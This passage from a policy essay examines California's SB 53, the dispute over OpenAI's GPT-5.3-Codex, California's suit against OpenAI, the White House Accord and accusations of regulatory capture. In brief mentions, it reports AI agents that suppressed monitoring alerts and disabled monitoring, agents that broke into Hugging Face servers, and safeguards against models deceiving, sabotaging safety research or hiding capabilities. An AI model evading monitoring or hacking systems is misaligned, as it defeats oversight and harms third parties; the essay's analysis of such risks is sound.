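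One reasonable argument for having two documents is that a company can set ambitious or experimental goals in the voluntary one without risking a fine each time it falls short. But the state may then be unable to enforce the company's strongest promises. The act defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, so an Attorney General might argue that a voluntary policy also counts as one. A court would have to decide whether a company can keep a policy outside that definition by giving it a different name.

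Anthropic's February change showed that a developer could publicly drop an important safety promise and still comply with SB 53. It is weaker evidence about the company's motives. It would be unfair to treat it as proof that Anthropic never meant its argument for binding rules, because someone who believed that argument would expect voluntary promises to fail under competition.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

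The first prominent allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came in February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* treated the model as OpenAI's first with "High" capability in cybersecurity, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold.

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, requires special safeguards meant to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed OpenAI had released such a model without these safeguards. If so, OpenAI had failed to follow its own framework, which SB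 53 had made legally binding.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal Safety Advisory Group had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. The company also had other protections in place, including safety training, automated monitoring, restricted access to advanced capabilities, and enforcement informed by threat intelligence (Fortune, 2026). Those measures seem aimed mainly at misuse by customers, whereas the Midas Project was worried about a model acting against its developer's wishes.

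OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 1047 under an earlier name, replied that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also doubted the finding on autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests.

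Whether OpenAI broke the law depends largely on what its framework meant before the release. If the framework already required safeguards only when both conditions were met, OpenAI was just explaining it. If high cyber capability alone was enough to require them, the explanation changed OpenAI's commitment, and the company should have either provided the safeguards or changed the framework.

Even if OpenAI sincerely believed it had complied, it could still have violated SB 53. The law's exemption for honest and reasonable mistakes might protect OpenAI's public claim of compliance, but it does not cover failing to follow a framework.

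The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI safety laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. In an October 2026 press release, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the California Department of Justice said it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws in general. Neither statement is a finding about GPT-5.3-Codex, so the claim of a breach remains an allegation.

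The dispute is still evidence that *c* may be hard to enforce. OpenAI wrote the rule, chose the tests that determined whether it applied, and judged the results. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a very low floor, because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed. Even so, lawyers and researchers could not agree on what OpenAI had promised.

### Why did California use older laws against OpenAI?

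California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the company had misled and endangered the public by knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* lists the claims as public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both rest on older, more general law than SB 53.

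The older laws let Bonta challenge the quality of OpenAI's precautions, even if those precautions matched its framework. He also asked for stronger remedies than SB 53 offers. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he wanted a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from practices he considered risky. For a large developer, that could cost far more than $1 million.

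SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the attack. Most of the incidents it makes reportable involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and a model that breaks into another company's servers without hurting anyone does not clearly qualify. The suit also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That is closer to the act's category for models that deceive their developers, but the state would still have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and increased the risk of catastrophe.

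Bonta also said that there had been 80 known incidents and that OpenAI's lack of transparency made their full extent unclear. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) lists stonewalling state investigations among the suit's accusations. OpenAI answered that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and was being singled out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

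A court has yet to judge these allegations, but they show that SB 53 is not the only source of *c*. If a company's public safety promises turn out to be deceptive, the state can also use general consumer and nuisance law, under which the company could lose more. This gives companies another reason to be careful about what they promise.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which asked companies for more than SB 53 does in some respects but had no legal force. The signatories were executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign.

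The one-page document calls for four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and makes sure that they do not hack other systems unintentionally.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the safeguards.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives the reviewers' reports.

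With the third layer, the signatories voluntarily accepted a kind of outside check that SB 53 does not require. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Audits at different companies could therefore vary greatly in rigour.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as telling the companies to police themselves. In the game, the Accord carries no legal penalty, so a signatory that cuts a safeguard risks only its reputation. The auditor reports to the company's own board, so rivals and the public might not learn of a failure. SB 53 is stronger here because a company that changes its framework has to disclose the change publicly.

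The Accord could still affect behaviour. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the document leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law. If each company expects the others to hire serious auditors, it has less to fear from doing so itself. But in the original game, a company would still gain by hiring a lenient one.

SB 53 could also give parts of the Accord some legal force in California. A signatory that wrote the four layers into its SB 53 framework would have to follow them until it changed the framework. SB 53 would not require the signatory to keep an independent auditor, but falsely claiming that one had checked its safeguards against catastrophic risk could violate the act's ban on misleading statements.

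### What does the law leave companies free to change?

SB 53 gives a company good reason to be honest about its safeguards, but it does not set how safe the company must be. The table shows how the law treats different ways of operating without a particular safeguard.

| What the company does | Treatment under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Promises the safeguard in its framework and secretly drops it | A violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million |
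| Drops it and claims publicly to have kept it | A further violation, unless the claim was reasonable and in good faith |
| Removes it from the framework openly | Allowed, if the company publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days |
| Promises it in vague terms and later reads them narrowly | Depends on whether the state can prove what the promise meant |
| Promises it only in a separate voluntary policy, then removes it | Probably allowed, unless a court treats the policy as part of the framework |
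| Never promises it | Allowed, if the framework covers the required subjects |

The legislature seems to have understood this limit. In SB 53's opening findings, it said it intended to create more transparency, but added that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks. The act does not make due care a legal duty, whereas SB 1047 would have imposed a duty of reasonable care that a company could not have escaped by rewriting a protocol.

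A legislature that wanted a stronger commitment could set a minimum standard or make frameworks harder to weaken. Either step would conflict with Anthropic's argument from uncertainty, which favours rules that companies can change easily as they learn. A company that discovers a test is useless should be able to replace it quickly, so *r* should be low, but *r* should be high if the company wants to drop a useful test because a rival has done so. The two good-faith reasons for a transparency law support different rules about changing a framework.

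One compromise would let companies strengthen or replace safeguards freely, but delay any weaker framework until an independent evaluator had reviewed it. The evaluator would have to judge whether a new safeguard was weaker than the old one or only different, a task SB 53 does not assign to anyone.

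## Were the rules a way to burden smaller rivals?

The charge that large AI companies backed these rules to keep out smaller rivals comes mostly from people who want fast development and freely available models. Readers can test it fairly directly by checking which developers SB 53 and Anthropic's own proposals cover.

### How the accusation began

In February 2025, before that year's laws were passed, Vice President JD Vance suggested at a Paris summit that AI companies asking for regulation might simply be trying to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made the accusation more specific in October, after Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published a speech.

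In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalled seeing frightening shapes in his dark bedroom as a child, then turning on the light and finding a pile of clothes. He wrote that when people turn on the light and look at today's AI systems, they find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He said he was deeply afraid, partly because AI systems had begun to write some of the code for their successors.

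Clark's policy requests were milder than his imagery. He urged the public to force developers to share data on employment and mental health and publish details about misaligned systems. He wanted a "transparency regime" in place before a crisis, and he did not ask for licences. But he said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could take as a plan.

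Sacks answered on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). He also said the company was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

Clark called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry, and compared transparency requirements to the labels on food and medicine. He said Anthropic would have preferred a federal standard and had backed SB 53 only because Congress had failed to make progress. A week later, Amodei published a statement that, according to 404 Media, stressed Anthropic's support for AI start-ups.

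Sacks's claim that Anthropic was responsible for state regulation is weak. Wiener wrote SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed it only five days before the final vote. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* found little evidence that Anthropic alone had caused states to act, and noted that OpenAI and Meta had also welcomed SB 53 once it passed. It also reported that Craft Ventures, the investment firm Sacks co-founded, had led a funding round for an AI start-up that July. Sacks's financial interests are as relevant as Anthropic's, though they don't refute his argument.

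### From disclosure to permission

Sacks went further in March 2026, saying on the *All-In* podcast, which he co-hosts, that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models", in which companies would need the government's consent to release a model or sell advanced chips abroad. MRC Free Speech America, a conservative campaign site, reports that he allowed that Anthropic might have acted from ideology rather than to shut out competitors. He still called it regulatory capture, because the regime would create "moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome".

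That is a different claim from the one he made in October. Under Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, an accuser has to show that the industry intended the shift away from the public interest. A company that sincerely supports a bad rule and protects itself by accident may do just as much damage, but that is not capture in their sense.

Sacks was also describing a requirement to get permission before releasing a model, which neither SB 53 nor Anthropic's July 2025 proposal contained. But three months after his remarks, Anthropic published proposals that would have let governments block dangerous releases, so he was right about the direction of the company's policy on models.

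In August, the investor Gavin Baker claimed on *All-In* that people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense", but Kahn reports that Sacks noted Amodei himself had not directly addressed it. The claim is hearsay, and the effect of the rules does not depend on whether it is true.

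Baker also argued that if AI is dangerous, society can either concentrate control of it among a few companies and politicians or spread it as widely as possible, and that history gives little reason to trust concentrated power. Open-model advocates find this argument persuasive. The Japanese technology site TechFeed reports that Yann LeCun, formerly a leading researcher at Meta, also supported open models. He compared AI to the printing press and the internet, which gave more people access to knowledge, and argued that society needs AI systems with varied values for the same reason it needs varied media.

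Amodei replied on X on 15 August that Baker had offered a false choice. He thought fair institutions could also spread power, and gave the example of courts, which protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. In his view, AI tends to concentrate power regardless of the law, because models improve as developers spend more on computing. Releasing a model's weights helps somewhat, he wrote, but it shifts power towards whoever has the most chips. He added that he supported testing before release and a body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokers. The idea of such a body for AI is associated with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

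Sacks thought the comparison with FINRA was "a total fig leaf" for a government agency that would test and approve models. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he called the proposed agency a repackaged "FDA for AI" (after the American drug regulator) and predicted that it would become "pure regulatory capture". So by August 2026, the two sides were mainly arguing about whether models should need approval. Arguments against requiring approval may not apply to requiring disclosure, partly for economic reasons.

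### When does a rule raise rivals' costs?

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, is the classic account of why an industry might want regulation. Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. A government can keep new competitors out, which is often worth more to established firms than a subsidy they would have to share with newcomers. It can also suppress substitutes for an industry's products and encourage complements. In Stigler's example, butter producers would like less margarine and more bread.

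His example fits AI companies well. A start-up that builds its product on Claude is Anthropic's customer and complements its business, while a company that releases a free model of similar quality offers a substitute. Anthropic could therefore sincerely support most start-ups and still profit from rules that hurt open-model developers.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs. For example, an industry-wide wage agreement might raise pay at every firm. A highly mechanised firm employs few people, so its costs rise much less than those of its labour-intensive rivals. If the rivals then charge more or produce less, the mechanised firm can gain more from higher prices and extra sales than it pays in extra wages.

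Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how such rules win political support. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons and argued for them publicly, while bootleggers quietly welcomed the bans because they profited from a day without legal competition. Sacks's March remarks imply that Anthropic might be both, a company that believes in the danger and also sells the permitted product. Yandle's account shows that this combination is possible, but not whether a particular rule burdens smaller rivals.

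For a safety rule to work in this way, several conditions have to hold:

- The rule covers the rivals, and they can't avoid it by staying small, moving abroad or changing their product.
- Compliance costs them more, relative to their sales, than it costs the company that supported the rule.
- The burden is large enough to make them raise prices, delay models or leave the market.
- Enough of their customers move to the supporting company to repay its own compliance costs.

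The last condition is easy for a large developer to meet. Suppose compliance costs the developer $2 million a year, it keeps 40 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, and it wins a quarter of any sales that its rivals lose. It breaks even once its rivals lose $20 million a year in sales, since $20 million × 0.25 × 0.40 is $2 million. That is a small amount in a market where the leading companies take in tens of billions. The fact that Anthropic also has to pay for compliance is therefore poor evidence that it had no motive to burden rivals.

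How much a rule burdens a rival also depends on the type of cost it imposes. Writing a safety framework costs about the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a million, so it gives a rival little reason to raise its prices. The cost hurts mainly if it is high enough to make entering or staying in the market unprofitable. A mandatory test before each release could do more harm because it can also delay the product.

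### Whom do the thresholds cover?

SB 53 excludes nearly all start-ups because it covers only developers above a compute threshold, and most of its duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in revenue. A start-up that builds software on top of Claude has no duties under the act, and neither does a company that trains small models from scratch.

A frontier developer with less revenue has some reporting duties but does not need a safety framework. Few young companies are likely to be in this position. SB 1047 paired the same compute threshold with $100 million in computing costs, which gives a rough idea of the spending involved. For a start-up with a training bill of that size, a $2 million compliance cost would add only 2 per cent.

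The table applies the same invented $2 million cost to companies of different sizes, assuming each has trained a model above the compute threshold. It compares SB 53's main duties with the possible revenue cut-off of around $100 million in Anthropic's July 2025 proposal.

| Annual revenue | $2 million as a share of revenue | SB 53's main duties | Anthropic's 2025 revenue cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
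| $50 million | 4 per cent, if the company were covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| $200 million | 1 per cent, if the company were covered | Exempt | Covered |
| Just over $500 million | 0.4 per cent | Covered | Covered |
| $50 billion | 0.004 per cent | Covered | Covered |

Relative to revenue, compliance costs a company just above SB 53's threshold a hundred times as much as it costs one with $50 billion in revenue. So critics are right that compliance has economies of scale, and Kahn, who defends regulation, concedes the same about restaurant chains. But a cost of 0.4 per cent of revenue is unlikely to drive a company with half a billion dollars in revenue out of the market, and an exempt start-up pays nothing for a safety framework.

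The result would change if compliance cost much more. At $20 million a year, the share would be 4 per cent for the company just above the threshold and 0.04 per cent for the giant. Independent audits, repeated outside tests and a large legal staff could push costs toward that level. SB 53, the law that prompted the critics' accusation, requires no outside audit or test, so their argument is weakest when applied to it.

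Anthropic's July 2025 proposal is slightly better evidence that the rules were a way to burden smaller rivals. Anthropic suggested a revenue cut-off of $100 million, which would have covered companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million that California's final SB 53 spares from its main duties. But it also suggested another possible cut-off, $1 billion a year in research or capital spending, which would have exempted all but the most heavily funded start-ups. Anthropic later accepted California's $500 million threshold, but the July proposal doesn't show that it had asked for one that high.

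The clearest call to narrow SB 53's exemption for small companies came from CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet, which opposed the bill. Their objection to the exemption may have been sincere, or they may have hoped that a wider bill would attract more opponents. Anthropic endorsed the bill with the exemption in place.

The law would probably have put little burden on Anthropic's larger competitors. Several of them already published safety frameworks, as Anthropic did, and even a rival without one could spend several million dollars on the work with little effect on its business if it had billions in revenue. Anthropic would gain far more from a law that kept competitors from weakening their safeguards than from one that merely gave them paperwork. The company openly made this argument, saying the law would level the playing field.

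### The objection from open models

Anthropic has most reason to fear losing customers to open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, beat leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in blind tests of front-end coding in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot planned to release the model's weights.

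Sacks accused Anthropic that month of trying to stop this competition. Some critics of Chinese open models wanted to label them as tainted by intellectual property theft, and Sacks argued that the label would "put a dagger through the heart" of open-source AI in America, because domestic companies build on those models. ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports his examples, the start-up Thinking Machines and the coding company Cursor, which he said had both built on an earlier Kimi model. A restriction of that kind could well raise small companies' costs by removing a free input, but it concerns trade and intellectual property, and SB 53 contains nothing like it.

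Open-weight developers can comply with SB 53 fairly easily. It requires them to publish the same kinds of documents as other developers, and its security provision concerns only unreleased weights. It doesn't require them to recall downloaded copies, and it has no duty of reasonable care like the one that worried Meta in SB 1047. An American law like this might even help Moonshot slightly, since California would find it harder to collect a penalty from a company in Beijing than from one in San Francisco.

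Standards that a model must meet before release would be much harder for open developers to satisfy. A company that serves its model from its own computers can monitor users, block dangerous requests and withdraw access, but people who download an open model can remove its safeguards. In Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), a summary of an August *All-In* episode, Sacks predicts that regulators will ban open models by holding everybody to one safety standard that open models will be unable to meet by design.

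This is a serious objection, because a rule can formally apply to all companies equally and still exclude one way of doing business. Suppose a regulator prohibits any model that gives substantial help with biological weapons after its safeguards have failed. A closed developer can argue that its monitoring would catch the misuse, but an open developer must show that the model is safe even after a hostile user has retrained it. That may be impossible for a sufficiently capable model.

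But the unequal burden may reflect an unequal risk. If the retrained model could help someone start an epidemic, the regulator has a public reason to stop its release, even if Anthropic gains customers. A fair standard would therefore compare the harm each model could do in the form people would actually use, without requiring every developer to have monitoring systems that only closed models can use. It should also account for LeCun's argument that society loses a variety of AI systems when it blocks an open release.

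### Could a light rule grow heavier?

A successful start-up will eventually pass the revenue threshold. The cost of compliance could give it a reason to stay just below, but only a weak one if it is growing fast. Suppose a company with $500 million in revenue keeps 10 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales. If compliance costs $2 million, it needs another $20 million in revenue to cover that. A company whose revenue doubles every year would add that much in about three weeks. SB 53 also uses the previous year's revenue, which gives a growing company some time to prepare.

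Small companies may also face demands from their customers. A bank that has read a large developer's safety framework might ask every AI supplier for a similar document, including a start-up with ten employees. SB 53 neither requires nor prevents this. Such requests would burden the start-up, but how much would depend on the buyers, and many large buyers question their suppliers about security anyway. To judge the law's effect, researchers would need to compare what customers asked of small AI companies before and after it came into force.

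Legislators could lower the thresholds later, though California would need a new statute to do so. Anthropic's endorsement still gives the critics some support, because the company wanted regulators to be able to update the rules.

A fixed compute threshold can also come to cover smaller companies without any amendment. If a training run of 10^26 FLOP cost $100 million and the price of computing fell by a third each year, the same run would cost about $30 million after three years, and more companies could afford it. SB 53's revenue threshold exempts smaller companies from its main duties, but a rule based on compute alone would not.

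The most substantial worry is that transparency laws set a precedent. Once a state has defined frontier developers, catastrophic risk and safety frameworks, a legislature can attach stricter duties to the same definitions. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced, shows how this might happen. Zvi writes in *AI #179 Part 2* that it keeps most of the structure of SB 53 and RAISE and adds a power to order an emergency shutdown.

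Amodei has also moved towards stricter rules. The legislative principles he published in November 2026 would let the government block internal training as well as commercial release if the risk was unacceptable, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary. When someone calls SB 53 harmless, critics can fairly reply that its most prominent corporate supporter now wants much more, though a company acting in good faith might also come to support stricter rules.

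### Would approval protect the leaders?

Waiting for approval could hurt a young company badly. Suppose a start-up has $60 million in cash, spends $10 million a month and earns nothing until it releases its first model. A three-month wait would use up half its cash. An established developer could keep selling its existing models while it waited.

But delay also hurts the leaders. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Willison (2026) quotes, points out that frontier developers depend on the few months after a release, before competition reduces their profit margins. Every week of delay shortens that period. If a regulator held back only the most advanced models, rivals would have more time to catch up, and the rule would work against Anthropic while it was ahead.

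The opposite fear is that the leaders would agree to slow down together. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's plan to "pace the frontier", or slow the development of the most advanced models, would greatly benefit incumbents and strangle new companies with rules. A pause could spare the leaders the expense of racing each other, but it would protect them from newcomers only if the newcomers slowed down too. Otherwise a follower could keep improving and take the leaders' customers, much as a producer outside an oil cartel can sell more when the members cut production.

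So who gains depends on how the rule is designed. A regulator that tests only models close to the current frontier gives followers some freedom until they catch up. If it instead tests every model above a fixed compute threshold, it will eventually test the followers' models too, even if the leaders are far ahead by then.

### How well do the texts support Amodei's reply?

In his August post, Amodei gave several examples to support his claim that Anthropic's proposals favour smaller competitors. They vary in strength.

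| Amodei's claim | How far the evidence supports it |
|---|---|
| SB 53 completely exempts companies below $500 million in revenue | Mostly. It exempts them from the main duties, but a smaller company that trains a frontier model still has reporting duties |
| SB 1047 also had a threshold, which Anthropic considered too low | Partly. The bill used training cost, not revenue. Anthropic asked for a higher minimum for fine-tuned models, and Amodei thought the amended thresholds would largely exempt smaller companies |
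| The federal testing that Anthropic advocates is more rigorous for frontier models | Plausible, but it depends on how the government writes and applies the tests |
| Pacing would slow the best models without restricting those catching up | Only as a statement of intent. He described this as Anthropic's "preferred implementation" |
| The right rules would leave room for open-weight models | Uncertain. He also supported testing open models as they approach the frontier |

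His claim that the rules disadvantage Anthropic is weaker than his claim that they spare small companies. SB 53's exemption does save smaller rivals the cost of compliance, but the paperwork is trivial for Anthropic, whose revenue was reportedly running at $65 billion a year by August 2026.

Amodei's 2026 proposals are also in tension with each other. In his June essay, he wrote that models above a compute threshold "should undergo mandatory testing by a qualified third party". That would cover a company with little revenue if its training run was large enough, including one that gives its model away. In August he described rules that would constrain the leaders but not companies catching up. The two are compatible only if the threshold rises as the leaders advance, or if less advanced models above it face much lighter tests.

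The claim that the 2025 transparency laws were a way to keep out smaller rivals therefore has little support. SB 53 exempts most of those rivals and costs the rest too little to drive them out. The claim is more plausible for mandatory testing and approval, because compliance could be expensive and a standard could exclude open models altogether. Anthropic could address much of this concern by asking for thresholds that are updated as frontier models advance, government funding for tests that small companies need, and a short legal deadline for approval decisions.

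## Were the rules a way to head off stricter ones?

People who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe tend to make nearly the opposite accusation. They suspect that the companies backed laws codifying their existing practices so that legislators would feel they had dealt with the problem. KQED's headline on the day Newsom signed SB 53 reflected this suspicion: *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

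Nobody disputes that SB 53 mostly codified existing practice. Anthropic wrote in its endorsement that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Encode (2025), which co-sponsored the bill, said in July that it would codify voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Encode saw this as a strength because the state would be able to enforce those commitments. The dispute is over whether the law took the place of something stricter.

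### What do the critics object to?

Some critics say that disclosure cannot stop a dangerous model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the act would not require a developer to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it found in a model already in use, or give the government emergency powers. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) compares AI with nuclear power, where regulators require safety committees, inspections and quality assurance programmes, and concludes that SB 53 is not enough for a technology that the law treats as potentially catastrophic.

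A companion piece, Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026), rates the act as "vague" on safety, accountability and governance. Even on transparency, the rating is only "partial". One reason is that the act includes no check on whether readers understand what companies publish.

This is a fair reading of the statute, except that a company that promises in its framework to reduce a risk must do so while the promise stands. That leads to another complaint, that the companies write their own standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a company could say, in effect, that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it thinks they are unimportant. That is only slightly exaggerated, since a framework must cover the required subjects but may describe a poor approach to them. The group adds that the state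 has no systematic way to check compliance and would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. It also quotes Newsom's verdict on the bill he signed, that it "does a little, not enough".

Both complaints are about the quality of the law and would be just as true if every company had opposed it, so they are little evidence of motive. Americans for Responsible Innovation also calls SB 53 a good first step, and mainly objects to copying its text into federal law. It argues that California passes hundreds of bills a year and can easily return to the subject, while Congress can take years to update a law even when everyone agrees on the change. If Congress copied SB 53, it might therefore never go further.

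The complaint about lobbying does bear on motive. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the companies' policy positions on the website AI Lab Watch, makes it most directly. In *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), he writes that all the American frontier companies oppose strong regulation to varying degrees, and that Anthropic "basically opposes regulation that goes beyond transparency". He also suspects that the companies are more hostile to regulation in private than in public, though he presents this only as an impression.

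Stein-Perlman's best evidence concerns Europe. He reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied against the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose models, apparently without opposing it in public. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) likewise records that Google DeepMind opposed classifying such models as high-risk and wanted regulators to concentrate on applications built with them. All of these companies except Meta later signed the Code of Practice, which offered a flexible way to meet the binding requirements they had fought. This is roughly what the accusation predicts, but signing the Code could not have headed off those requirements because it did not replace them.

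The case against Anthropic is more mixed. Stein-Perlman does not list it among the companies that lobbied against the AI Act, but he reports that Jack Clark criticised New York's RAISE Act in 2025, when the bill was still stricter than SB 53. Anthropic now counts RAISE among the laws it has advocated, so its enthusiasm seems to have grown as the act became milder. This lends the charge some support, although a company can reasonably object to a draft and support a revision.

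Critics also point to the SB 1047 amendments, several of which Anthropic had requested. In *California SB 1047*, Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024) blamed the technology lobby for turning "a watchdog into a lapdog". They had founded the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that wanted the bill to cover training data as well. Stein-Perlman thinks many people overestimated how much Amodei's August 2024 letter supported the amended bill, since someone who considers a bill only slightly better than nothing may prefer to wait for a better one.

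Wiener saw Anthropic differently. When it endorsed SB 53, he said its position on safety was never hard to predict, unlike those of many AI companies, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Wiener had negotiated with Anthropic over SB 1047 and knew the history better than most, but he also needed votes that week and had good reason to flatter a supporter.

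### How can a mild rule prevent a strict one?

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) offers an economic theory of why companies sometimes cut pollution before any law requires it. In its model, companies first choose how far to restrain themselves, and citizens then decide whether to organise and lobby for a law. The more the companies have already done, the less citizens can gain from a campaign, so a large enough concession makes the campaign not worth its cost. The paper's data on releases of toxic chemicals fit the theory, since companies cut their releases more when the threat of regulation grew, as measured by membership of conservation groups.

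To apply the idea to AI, suppose a strict law would be worth 10 to the public. Safety groups can campaign for it at a cost of 2, with a 30 per cent chance of success. The expected benefit is 3, so they go ahead, for an expected net gain of 1.

Suppose the legislature first passes a mild law worth 4. A strict law would add only another 6, and 30 per cent of 6 is 1.8, which is less than the campaign costs, so the groups give up and the public keeps the 4. The companies also gain. If the strict law would cost them 12 and the mild one 1, they have replaced an expected cost of 3.6 with a certain cost of 1.

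The public is also better off here, with 4 instead of 1. Maxwell and colleagues identify conditions under which this happens and both sides gain, because neither has to pay for a political fight. So even if a company did back a mild law to prevent a strict one, the public is not necessarily worse off.

The critics fear instead that the mild law will be worth little but make the issue look settled. Defenders of SB 53 hope that an equally modest law will produce evidence that makes a stricter one easier to pass. The table compares the possibilities, assuming that a campaign costs 2 in each case.

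| | Value of the mild law | Chance that a campaign succeeds | Expected gain from a campaign, before its cost | Do safety groups campaign? | Expected result for the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mild law** | 0 | 30 per cent | 3 | Yes | 1 |
| **Substantial mild law** | 4 | 30 per cent | 1.8 | No | 4 |
| **Weak law that makes the subject look closed** | 0.5 | 10 per cent | 0.95 | No | 0.5 |
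| **Weak law that produces useful evidence** | 0.5 | 50 per cent | 4.75 | Yes | 3.25 |

A weak law leaves the public worse off than no law if it makes people think the problem is solved. Zvi describes this danger in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, written in June 2026 about proposals for a federal law. He called the existing state laws "pretty weaksauce" compromises and feared that Congress would dilute them further, and that people might then treat frontier risk as fixed. He also worried that a first proposal could become the best one on offer, which safety advocates would have to spend their effort defending. He was warning about what might happen whatever the companies intend, and he thought OpenAI's blueprint was better than he had expected.

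For companies to head off a strict law in this way, several things have to be true:

- A strict law is a real possibility.
- Its supporters find campaigning expensive.
- The mild rule satisfies enough of those supporters, or enough legislators, to stop the campaign.
- Nobody can easily reopen the subject later.

If one company restrains itself to calm the public, its competitors benefit even if they do nothing. A mild law requires all of them to act, which gives an industry a reason to prefer it to voluntary promises.

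Stein-Perlman's own account casts doubt on the first condition. He wrote in September 2025 that strong regulation was "not on the table". If so, the companies had little to head off by backing SB 53. He could answer that they had helped rule it out, but that would be a complaint about their opposition to SB 1047, and Anthropic's part in that was quite different from OpenAI's or Meta's. But he was probably too pessimistic about what legislatures would pass. New York's had approved the stricter version of RAISE that June, so companies that disliked strict rules did have something to worry about.

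### The cigarette warning label of 1965

American tobacco companies used this strategy successfully. After the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) prepared to require health warnings on cigarette packets and in advertisements. Earle Clements, a former Senate majority whip who was then the industry's lobbyist, realised that the companies could not avoid a label. According to EBSCO's research guide, he urged the six major manufacturers to ask Congress for a labelling law, because they could lobby elected politicians for a milder label than the commission would choose.

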